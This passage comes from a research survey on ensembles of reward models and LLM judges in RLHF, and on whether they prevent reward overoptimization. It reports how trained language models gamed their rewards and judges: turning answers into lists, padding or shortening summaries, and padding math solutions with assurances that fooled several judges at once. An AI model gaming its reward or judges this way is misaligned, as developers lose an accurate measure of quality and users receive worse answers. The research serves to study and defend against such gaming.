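Such a low score can make sense if the members are a small sample from a normal distribution, since the true reward could then be below all five scores. But four scores of 1 and one of 11 do not look like a normal sample, and they give no reason to expect a reward of −5. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution limited to the members' own scores could justify a value below the lowest score, and their full formula never produces one.

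The penalty protects against a single inflated score, but it also rejects an excellent answer that only one member scores highly. The minimum and the median would not reward that answer either, but unlike the penalty, they would not rank it below answers that every member scores lower.

### Estimating uncertainty from a few members

A penalty also needs a reliable estimate of the variance, which five members do not provide. For normal scores, the typical relative error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 20% for 51. With only five members, the definition of variance also matters: dividing by K − 1 instead of K, as Hahami and colleagues do, raises the variance from 16 to 20 and lowers the penalized scores from −5 and 1 to −7 and −1.

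The full formula has a different problem. It is too optimistic when applied to a few members. Suppose the rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 5, and β = 1. The correct pessimistic score is then 12.5 below the mean. But the lowest of five draws averages only 5.8 below the mean, and the formula can't give a score below the lowest draw. A small sample usually misses the very low values that matter most. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) describes the same bias in finance and other high-stakes decisions, where this formula is a standard measure of risk.

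Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, since the higher terms of the series are even harder to estimate from five scores than the variance is. This default is reasonable when the members' standard deviation is well below β. When it is larger, the penalty can reach the absurd values in the table, and the full formula or the minimum is safer.

Banerjee and colleagues subtract a baseline for the prompt from an answer's score, then divide the difference by the variance of the members' scores instead of subtracting the variance. An overrated answer above the baseline stays above it, but training pushes towards it less strongly. They prove that, in a model with normal errors and small updates, weighting by the full covariance of the errors minimizes the chance of making the language model worse. Dividing by each answer's own variance is the special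 case in which errors on different answers are uncorrelated.

That proof assumes that the developer knows the variances. In simulations where the variances differed by up to a factor of 50, the chance of making things worse was 3.4% when the method ignored uncertainty and 0.8% when it used the true variances. With variances estimated from ten members the chance was 1.3%, and with five it was 2.3%. With three it rose to 5.2%, which was worse than ignoring uncertainty. Dividing by the variance also means that when members share an error, the overrated answer gets more weight the more closely they agree on it.

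If the distribution of r has a heavy lower tail, the average of exp(−r/β) is infinite for every β, and the pessimistic score is minus infinity. With five members the formula still gives a finite number, but a single low score can determine it. For heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based rules such as conditional value at risk, which averages a fixed share of the worst outcomes. For example, averaging the lowest two of five scores gives 1 for the poor answer that one member overrates and 6 for the good answer that one member underrates. It still gives 11 for a poor answer that all five members overrate.

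### Rewarding uncertainty instead

Reversing the signs in the formula gives an optimistic score:

β · log E[exp(r/β)].

This combined score is never below the mean. If the members' scores are normally distributed, it equals μ + σ²/(2β), so disagreement now raises an answer's score. As β approaches zero, the combined score approaches the highest member's score. With β = 1, the poor answer that one member overrates gets 9.4, compared with 1.2 under the pessimistic formula.

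Hahami and colleagues derive this version from a Bayesian argument that includes no protection against exploitation. Using this version with a fixed ensemble would steer the search towards the answers that some member overrates most.

Optimism can be useful when people will judge the new answers. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes methods that refit the reward model after each round of feedback. The fitting objective favours a high achievable reward as well as a good match to the existing comparisons. The reward model therefore overestimates uncertain rewards, which leads the language model to try those answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) encourages the same kind of exploration without measuring uncertainty explicitly, by favouring kinds of answers that the model has rarely produced. With both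 approaches, people soon judge an overrated answer and their feedback can correct its score, whereas a fixed ensemble repeats the mistake throughout training.

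## Do ensembles of reward models stop overoptimization in experiments?

Ensembles of reward models often reduce overoptimization in experiments but do not reliably stop it. The two main early studies, both from 2023, reached different conclusions about how close ensembles come to stopping it, and newer tests mostly support the more pessimistic conclusion. Most of this work builds on a 2022 experiment that made overoptimization cheap to measure.

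### A reward model in place of human judgment

To observe overoptimization, researchers have to measure true quality throughout optimization, which would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels, and optimized language models against the proxies.

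As optimization went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score generally kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain closely followed

- d(α − γd) for best-of-n
- d(α − γ log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and γ are constants fitted to each proxy. A large α means that early optimization raises quality quickly, and a large γ means that the decline comes soon. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2γ) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if quality peaks at 2 nats, or about 19 draws, the whole gain is gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

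Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit formula for the effect of data. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score stopped rising sooner, but at any given divergence it was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

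The experiment also helps explain what an ensemble can and cannot fix. If a proxy's error is independent of quality and both are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy score:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. Averaging five members with independent errors would raise that share to five-sixths. But this kind of noise only slows progress and never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. An ensemble can prevent that failure only if its members extrapolate differently.

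The gold model is itself a reward model, so this design counts any exploit that also raises the gold model's score as an improvement in quality. Gao and colleagues caution that their results might not transfer to human judgment, partly because reward models may be substantially correlated.

### Five members that differ only in their seed

Coste and colleagues used this design in the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Human annotators often disagree on a quarter of comparisons or more, so they ran the experiment both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. The five ensemble members shared the same flipped labels.

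In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the minimum and uncertainty-penalized rules showed no overoptimization with either clean or noisy (flipped) labels. The mean rule showed none with clean labels, but its gold score eventually declined with noisy ones. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels.

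Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and uncertainty-penalized rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the language model so close to its starting point that it lost much of the potential gain.

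Coste and colleagues also tracked the members' disagreement during PPO. Under the mean rule, the variance of the members' scores nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Under the uncertainty-penalized rule, it grew by only about 20% with noisy labels. We would expect this if training against the mean favored answers that some members overrate, but disagreement could also grow simply because the answers become less like the training data.

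Going from three ensemble members to four made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth made little. This is only weak evidence that the members share errors, because a fifth member would shrink the error of the average by only 11% even if the members' errors were fully independent.

### Human preferences and more varied members

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on human preference data and varied how much the members had in common. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. From these, they built pretraining-seed ensembles, whose five members each came from a different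 pretrained model, and fine-tuning-seed ensembles, whose five members all came from the same one.

The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. The first two used human comparisons of answers, and the third used a dataset for checking whether one text supports another.

The 25 reward models performed similarly on ordinary test data. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each selected the best of 16 answers, their selections differed more than half the time, both on Reddit summaries and on assistant answers. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed also overrated each other's selections, scoring them higher than reward models from other pretraining seeds did. Reward models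 that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore share many errors.

An earlier result suggested the same problem. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that using an ensemble of language reward models to choose which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because the ensemble members shared a pretrained model.

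The more varied ensembles did better, though the differences were modest. On Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the best of up to 64 answers with the starting model's answers, using a larger reward model as the judge. With the largest reward models, pretraining-seed ensembles using the mean rule won 90% of comparisons, fine-tuning-seed ensembles using the same rule won 87.3%, and single reward models won 85.3%. The pretraining-seed ensembles therefore lost about a third fewer comparisons than single models, and the fine-tuning-seed ensembles lost about a seventh fewer.

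The choice of rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models, often with fine-tuning-seed ensembles, and least with pretraining-seed ensembles, where it happened only at the smallest size. But this judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they switched to PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. A judge trained on the same data as the members can evidently miss some of the errors it shares with them.

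### Exploits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then measured simple features of the outputs of models trained with a pretraining-seed ensemble under the mean rule, and of models trained with each of its members alone.

| Task | Change during training against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Assistant answers | About half of the answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data |
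| Reddit summaries | Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post |
| News summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

These habits are appealing because a list looks organized, a long summary leaves less out, and a summary without numbers contains fewer claims that could be wrong. But a reader who wanted a short summary or an exact figure would be worse off.

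The human data explain only part of this. In the Reddit data, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected assistant answers, so counting them in the data would not have predicted the exploit. The five members also did not reward lists equally. Training against each of three members raised the share of answers with lists to about half, and so did training against the ensemble. Optimizing the mean reward can therefore produce an exploit that only a majority of members strongly reward.

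Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement gave no warning because training moves the language model towards answers far from the reward models' training data. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close calls, but they underestimate it for these distant answers, where all the members may extrapolate the same way.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models, but that an ensemble alone did not always prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious rules practically eliminate overoptimization, at least with a small KL penalty, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that some exploits survive every ensemble they tried.

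The variety of the members cannot explain this. Coste and colleagues used the less varied kind of ensemble and got the better results.

The labels are a more likely explanation. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random adds errors but no consistent preference. If the gold model scores one kind of answer higher, that kind is still labeled better in about three-quarters of the noisy comparisons. Each member fits the flipped labels somewhat differently, so an ensemble is good at removing these errors. Human raters, however, can have consistent tastes, such as a slight preference for longer answers, and every member can learn them.

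The measurements also differed. In the gold-model design, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If it gave lists high scores, a language model that learned to write only lists would appear to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the language model's output and used a judge from outside the preference data. Both steps revealed problems that a gold score might not show.

The studies probably ranked the rules differently because they searched to different extents. In best-of-n, Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 answers per prompt, whereas Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500. The rules differ most on rare answers that ensemble members score very differently, and 64 draws seldom include one. The difference in search cannot explain the surviving exploits, though, because those appeared in reinforcement learning, which moves a model much further.

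*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that fits both results. It assumes that the ensemble's members are independent draws from the same training procedure and that all scores are bounded. As the number of members n grows, a model trained on their average score approaches the quality it would reach if trained on the average over all reward models the procedure could produce, and the difference shrinks like 1/√n. If the procedure has no consistent bias, this limit is the same as training on true quality, but a larger ensemble reproduces any consistent bias more exactly.

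The theorem gives a weaker guarantee when the KL penalty β is small. In the worst case, its error bound contains the factor exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With M = 5, this factor is about 22,000 at β = 1 and nearly a billion at β = 0.5. A small remaining error in the average score could still have a large effect under hard optimization. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments, so the theorem explains the earlier findings but adds no new evidence for them.

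### Cheaper ensembles

Training and running five full reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers soon looked for ways to use less. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built ensembles from low-rank adapters. An adapter keeps a model's large weight matrices frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to each. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, so each extra ensemble member needs few resources to train and store.

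In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several reward models to get a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member. The merged model's score is exactly the average of the members' scores if they differ only in the final linear layer, and approximates that average if earlier layers differ too. Because the merged model gives only one score per answer, a developer can no longer take the minimum of the members' scores or penalize disagreement among them.

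Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both methods used only members that came from the same pretrained model. These methods let ensembles need fewer computing resources, but they don't remove the errors that members inherit from pretraining.

Fu and Xue (2026) tested another way of merging in *UMM-RM*. They copied certain layers of a language model eight times, trained the copies to handle different inputs, then merged them into one reward model. One copy was active on every input and received three-quarters of the weight in the merge. In PPO training with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), they compared the merged model with four-member ensembles under the mean, minimum and uncertainty-penalized rules, and with weight averaging over three reward models. In its two better configurations, training against the merged model generally produced higher gold scores than all of these alternatives.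 The gold score still fell after its peak, but far less than with an ordinary reward model.

The comparison used only one small model, and some baselines were weak. In a separate accuracy test on assistant answers, the ordinary reward model chose the human-preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The three ensembles chose it about 55% of the time.

### When an ensemble does worse than one model

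A developer with a fixed budget can train one large reward model or several smaller ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared a single reward model with an uncertainty-penalized ensemble of three smaller ones. They trained language models using a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the trained model's output to a human-written one.

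| Task and language model | Before training | Single reward model | Three smaller members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
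| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The ensemble did worse than the single reward model in all four summarization settings and better in both instruction settings. But in the instruction settings, training against the single reward model lowered the win rate, and the ensemble only kept it at about its level before training.

The smaller size of the ensemble members may explain part of this result, since Gao and colleagues had found that small reward models overoptimize more. It does not explain all of it, because larger members did not help in the worst case, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The evidence is limited because four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run, and the ensemble was a baseline in a paper that proposes a competing method. However, Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold-model win rate, which made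 the comparison fairer to the ensemble.

Their own method estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. It asks how little the model's final layer would have to change to reverse its verdict on an answer. Write h for the features that the final layer receives for this answer, h̄ for their average over the group, and A for the answer's advantage. Because the layer is linear, the smallest change in its weights that flips the sign of A has length

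|A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method gives less weight to answers for which this length is small, and can reverse the update on the most fragile ones. It had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, including 60.0% with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. But like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, it still needed a KL penalty, and the gold score collapsed when the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001.

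### Does cautious training beforehand backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that training a model more cautiously before optimizing it against a reward makes later reward hacking worse. They first trained three versions of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Each version had a different strength of penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems against the average score of three reward models, and measured its accuracy.

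They measured damage by adding up the gap between reward growth and accuracy growth over the periods when reward grew faster. The total was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest. Disagreement among the reward models rose in the same order.

These results do not support the claim. Three values fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, so the paper's perfect rank correlation is weak evidence. The gap was also negative most of the time, meaning accuracy had grown more than the reward, relative to their starting values. In the run with the weakest penalty, the gap reached about minus three million, probably because the measured starting accuracy was zero. The formula divides by the starting accuracy plus about 0.0000001, so an accuracy of 36% later in the run would then produce a gap of that size.

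The proposed mechanism also fails. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty makes the model's outputs less varied, and so easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But their measure of variety was nearly the same in all three runs, and they conclude from a proof in their appendix that variety rises with the penalty. The penalty in the second stage of training also grew with the penalty in the first, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The experiment also doesn't directly test the minimum or uncertainty-penalized rules, because all three runs used the mean.

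### Judges from different model families

Ensemble members built from different companies' models should have less in common than members that differ only in their random seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested such an ensemble on school mathematics problems. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base by asking a judge whether each answer was correct and rewarding the model with the log probability that the judge assigned to "Yes". When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers.

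When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to pad its solutions with assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then added three judges from other model families (Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The model had again learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the judges scored highly.

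This failure cannot come from one judge giving an extremely high score, because a log-probability is never above zero. A single very low score, however, pulls the average down sharply. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average log-probability is the same as if all four had given it 31%. An answer therefore scores well only if nearly every judge gives "Yes" a high probability. The exploit succeeded because judges from four families had overlapping weaknesses.

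Rentschler and Roberts returned to the original setup and gave the judge the correct answers to a fraction of the training problems, which worked better than adding three judges. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers to 1%.

A stronger judge can also help. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on similar problems, using one judge at a time. The table shows how often each judge accepted wrong answers before training and late in training.

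| Judge | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were much harder to fool, but this varied widely among judges of similar size from different families. Wang does not call the judges' failure overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues, because accuracy on new problems never clearly improved before the judges began to fail. Wang tested no ensembles, but the differences between judges matter for anyone building one. Under the mean rule, adding the two smaller Qwen judges to the largest would give the model two judges that are easier to fool. Under the minimum rule, the largest could still reject a wrong answer that fooled the other two, but on its own it accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

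## How much independent evidence do several judges give?

Judges from four model families can all accept the same padded solution, so counting the judges in an ensemble overestimates how much independent evidence they provide. Adjusting the count for the correlation between their errors gives a more realistic estimate.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose K judges score answers on a common scale, each judge's errors have mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing the total by K² gives the variance of the average error:

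σ² · (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

Independent judges would give σ²/K. The K correlated judges therefore reduce the variance only as much as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of judges. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for samples of people who resemble each other.

If ρ is positive, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 give as much evidence as 1.7 independent judges, and a thousand would give just under 2 judges' worth. A negative correlation would make the effective number larger than K, because the errors would partly cancel, but the measured averages are all positive.

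### Measured correlations

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. At this correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above about 2.6.

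All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of the 51, the nine judges gave the same wrong answer. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer would need some correct answers to identify that judge.

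Using judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. On a task closer to reward modelling, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges gave as much evidence as 2.0 independent judges.

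Part of this correlation comes from ambiguous sentences, where a judge can reasonably disagree with the majority. Kohli estimates that ten randomly chosen people would be worth only 5.8 independent votes on the same items. But ambiguity is not the main cause, because the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Adding more judges made almost no difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on items from the same three datasets and found them worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. They also measured how far the judges' answers departed from the spread of human answers. Averaging 32 independent judges would leave 3% of the variance of these departures, but averaging the actual judges left 34% to 44%. The effective number depends somewhat on what counts as an error, and when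 the aim was to reproduce the spread of human answers, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

Replacing some of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones can improve an ensemble. Li and colleagues started with the most accurate judges for ensembles of five and seven, then swapped out at most two for less accurate ones. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly raised accuracy, because some of the most accurate judges largely duplicated each other.

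An ensemble with a small effective number of judges can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as a colour or material. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Yet their majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

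This comparison is biased towards the ensemble. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label for 89% of the products because the majority vote agreed with it, so on those products a single judge could be counted as wrong but the majority could not. Their comparison of models and prompts is more informative. Errors correlated at 0.53 when the same model used different prompts and at 0.34 when the models differed. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

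*RoPoLL* (2026) reports lower ceilings of about 1.4 to 2.0 effective judges for a pool of 13. These are probably too low, because they come from correlations between the judges' scores rather than between their errors. Accurate judges give similar scores partly because they are right. If true quality and each judge's error have equal variance, two judges' scores correlate at 0.5 even when their errors are independent.

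Language models also make the same errors on tasks other than judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models). Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. This is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but an ensemble of judges would have trouble with tempting mistakes too.

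More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and, where known, shared architectures. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining errors more alike. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

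### What disagreement leaves out

Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a shared part c and an independent part u. The correlation ρ between judges' errors is then the shared part's fraction of the variance, Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)). Averaging K judges leaves an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/K. It removes the rest of a single judge's error variance, (1 − 1/K) · Var(u), which equals the expected disagreement among the judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, 54% of a judge's error variance appears as disagreement and the other 46% stays in the average. With nine independent judges, the figures would be 89% and 11%.

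Afrin and Shihab's proof that the judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error takes only a few lines. Write judge i's score as true quality plus an error, rᵢ = q + eᵢ. Take any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Now suppose instead that true quality is q + h and that every judge's error is eᵢ − h. Judge i's score is then

(q + h) + (eᵢ − h) = q + eᵢ = rᵢ.

Every score is the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from the scores, including disagreement, is also the same. But the average error differs by h. For example, if all the judges score long answers higher, long answers may be better, or the judges may share a bias towards length.

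Outside measures of quality, such as human ratings or checked solutions, can distinguish between these explanations. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to factual claims. When the judges accept a claim but the risk of a shared mistake is high, the method sends the claim to be checked against outside evidence.

If a developer estimates each judge's error by subtracting an outside measure from the judge's score, any error in that measure looks like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise with variance τ² in the outside measure adds τ² to the estimated variance of the judges' average error. The developer can avoid this by using two outside measures with independent errors, calculating the judges' average error against each, and taking the covariance of the two results, in which the noise cancels. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one noisy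 measure gave an estimate of 1.63 and two gave 0.62.

In practice, good outside measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must have been a poor measure of quality there.

Disagreement is also a weak guide to error in experiments. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles on preference labels from another reward model, so the correct probabilities were known exactly. They compared the members' disagreement about each pair of summaries with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 at best, with 42 members, where disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

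Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolation, that thousands of ensemble members might give good enough estimates. But their members all came from one pretrained model, and adding more makes the measure of disagreement more precise without revealing errors they all share. *RewardUQ* (2026), a later comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, found that model size and initialization affected performance most.

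### How far a search can overstate quality

Best-of-n favours answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab bound the resulting overstatement, which is the chosen answer's average score minus its true quality. Let v be the variance of the average error, and assume that this error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v. The expected overstatement from n draws is then at most

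√(2v log n).

The bound leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, because such an error cannot affect the choice.

The proof uses the fact that the exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials of all the errors. The tail assumption limits the average of exp(λ · error) to exp(λ²v/2) for every λ > 0. The expected largest error is therefore at most

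(1/λ) · log(n · exp(λ²v/2)) = (log n)/λ + λv/2,

and choosing λ = √(2 log n / v) makes this as small as possible.

The table gives the bound for 1,000 draws when each judge's error has a variance of 1.

| Judges | Variance of the average error | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3.7 |
| Nine, correlation 0.39 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.39 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| Nine, independent | 0.11 | 1.2 |

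Nine correlated judges provide less than half the reduction that nine independent ones would, and adding more judges hardly helps. The difference is larger when measured in draws. The bound for nine correlated judges exceeds 1.2 at six draws, while the bound for independent judges takes about 1,000 draws to get that high. Nine correlated judges are still much better than one. Their bound reaches 3.7 only after about 3.6 million draws.

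The correlation of 0.39 is Kohli's figure for verdicts on different questions. Errors on several answers to the same prompt could be more or less correlated, so these figures are an illustration. The bound is also somewhat loose, since for a single judge with normal errors, the largest of 1,000 errors averages 3.2, while the bound is 3.7.

A second bound limits the average gap in quality between the best available answer and the chosen one to 2√(2v log n). Both bounds also apply to a search that adapts as it goes, but only if the errors remain centred on zero and light-tailed given everything the search has already found. Training can break this condition by moving the model towards answers that the judges systematically overrate.

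### A test with five reward models

Afrin and Shihab used five reward models, three of them versions of DeBERTa, to test how much an ensemble helps in practice. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Each rule then chose one answer per problem, and the measure of true quality was whether the final answer was correct.

| Rule | Problems with a correct choice, out of 120 |
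|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Uncertainty-penalized | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariances | 13 |

Averaging all five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model did. This improvement was small and uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. Averaging also clearly reduced overstatement. No other rule reliably beat the plain mean on quality. Three scored higher, but each by only one problem.

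This result is weak evidence that the rules are equally good. The language model solved only 3% of the problems, and just 44 of the 120 had a correct answer among the 32 draws, which left little room for one rule to outperform another. The test also covered only one kind of task and used only 32 draws per problem.

In an earlier audit, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four of these reward models provided only as much evidence as about 1.5 independent ones. They measured quality with another reward model, and noise in that model lowers the estimate. As the ensemble grew from one model to four, its overstatement of quality fell by a third or more, but the loss in quality relative to the best available answer fell by only 10% to 16%.

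They also derived a guarantee that requires scores in a fixed range and two outside measures of quality instead of the assumption about tails. With 80 problems for calibration, the guarantee was uninformative in all 855 cases they tried. They estimate that a precise guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

### When all the judges fail together

Pairwise correlations between judges don't determine how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this with an example that also applies to judges. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time. Every pairwise correlation is then zero, and the effective number of judges is three. The table shows three sets of probabilities that fit this description.

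| Number of judges wrong | Independent | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| One | 3/8 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Two | 3/8 | 3/4 | 0 |
| All three | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |

The judges have the same error rates and pairwise correlations in both cases, but they never all fail together in case A and do so a quarter of the time in case B.

Chen also measured how often 67 language models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the normal distribution and the average correlation predicted 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair of language models predicted 2.3%. The first prediction method was exact for two language models and became less accurate as more were included.

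The task format also mattered. When 18 models had to write their own answers to 79 graduate-level science questions, all of them failed the same 10. In the multiple-choice version, at least one model answered each question correctly.

The evidence from the mathematics problems is limited. With only 17 joint failures, the ratio of the observed rate to the first prediction could plausibly be from 1.7 to 3.4. A mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong, and a few such mistakes among the 17 would noticeably inflate the observed rate. Chen's models solved problems rather than judged answers, so the rates may not carry over to judges.

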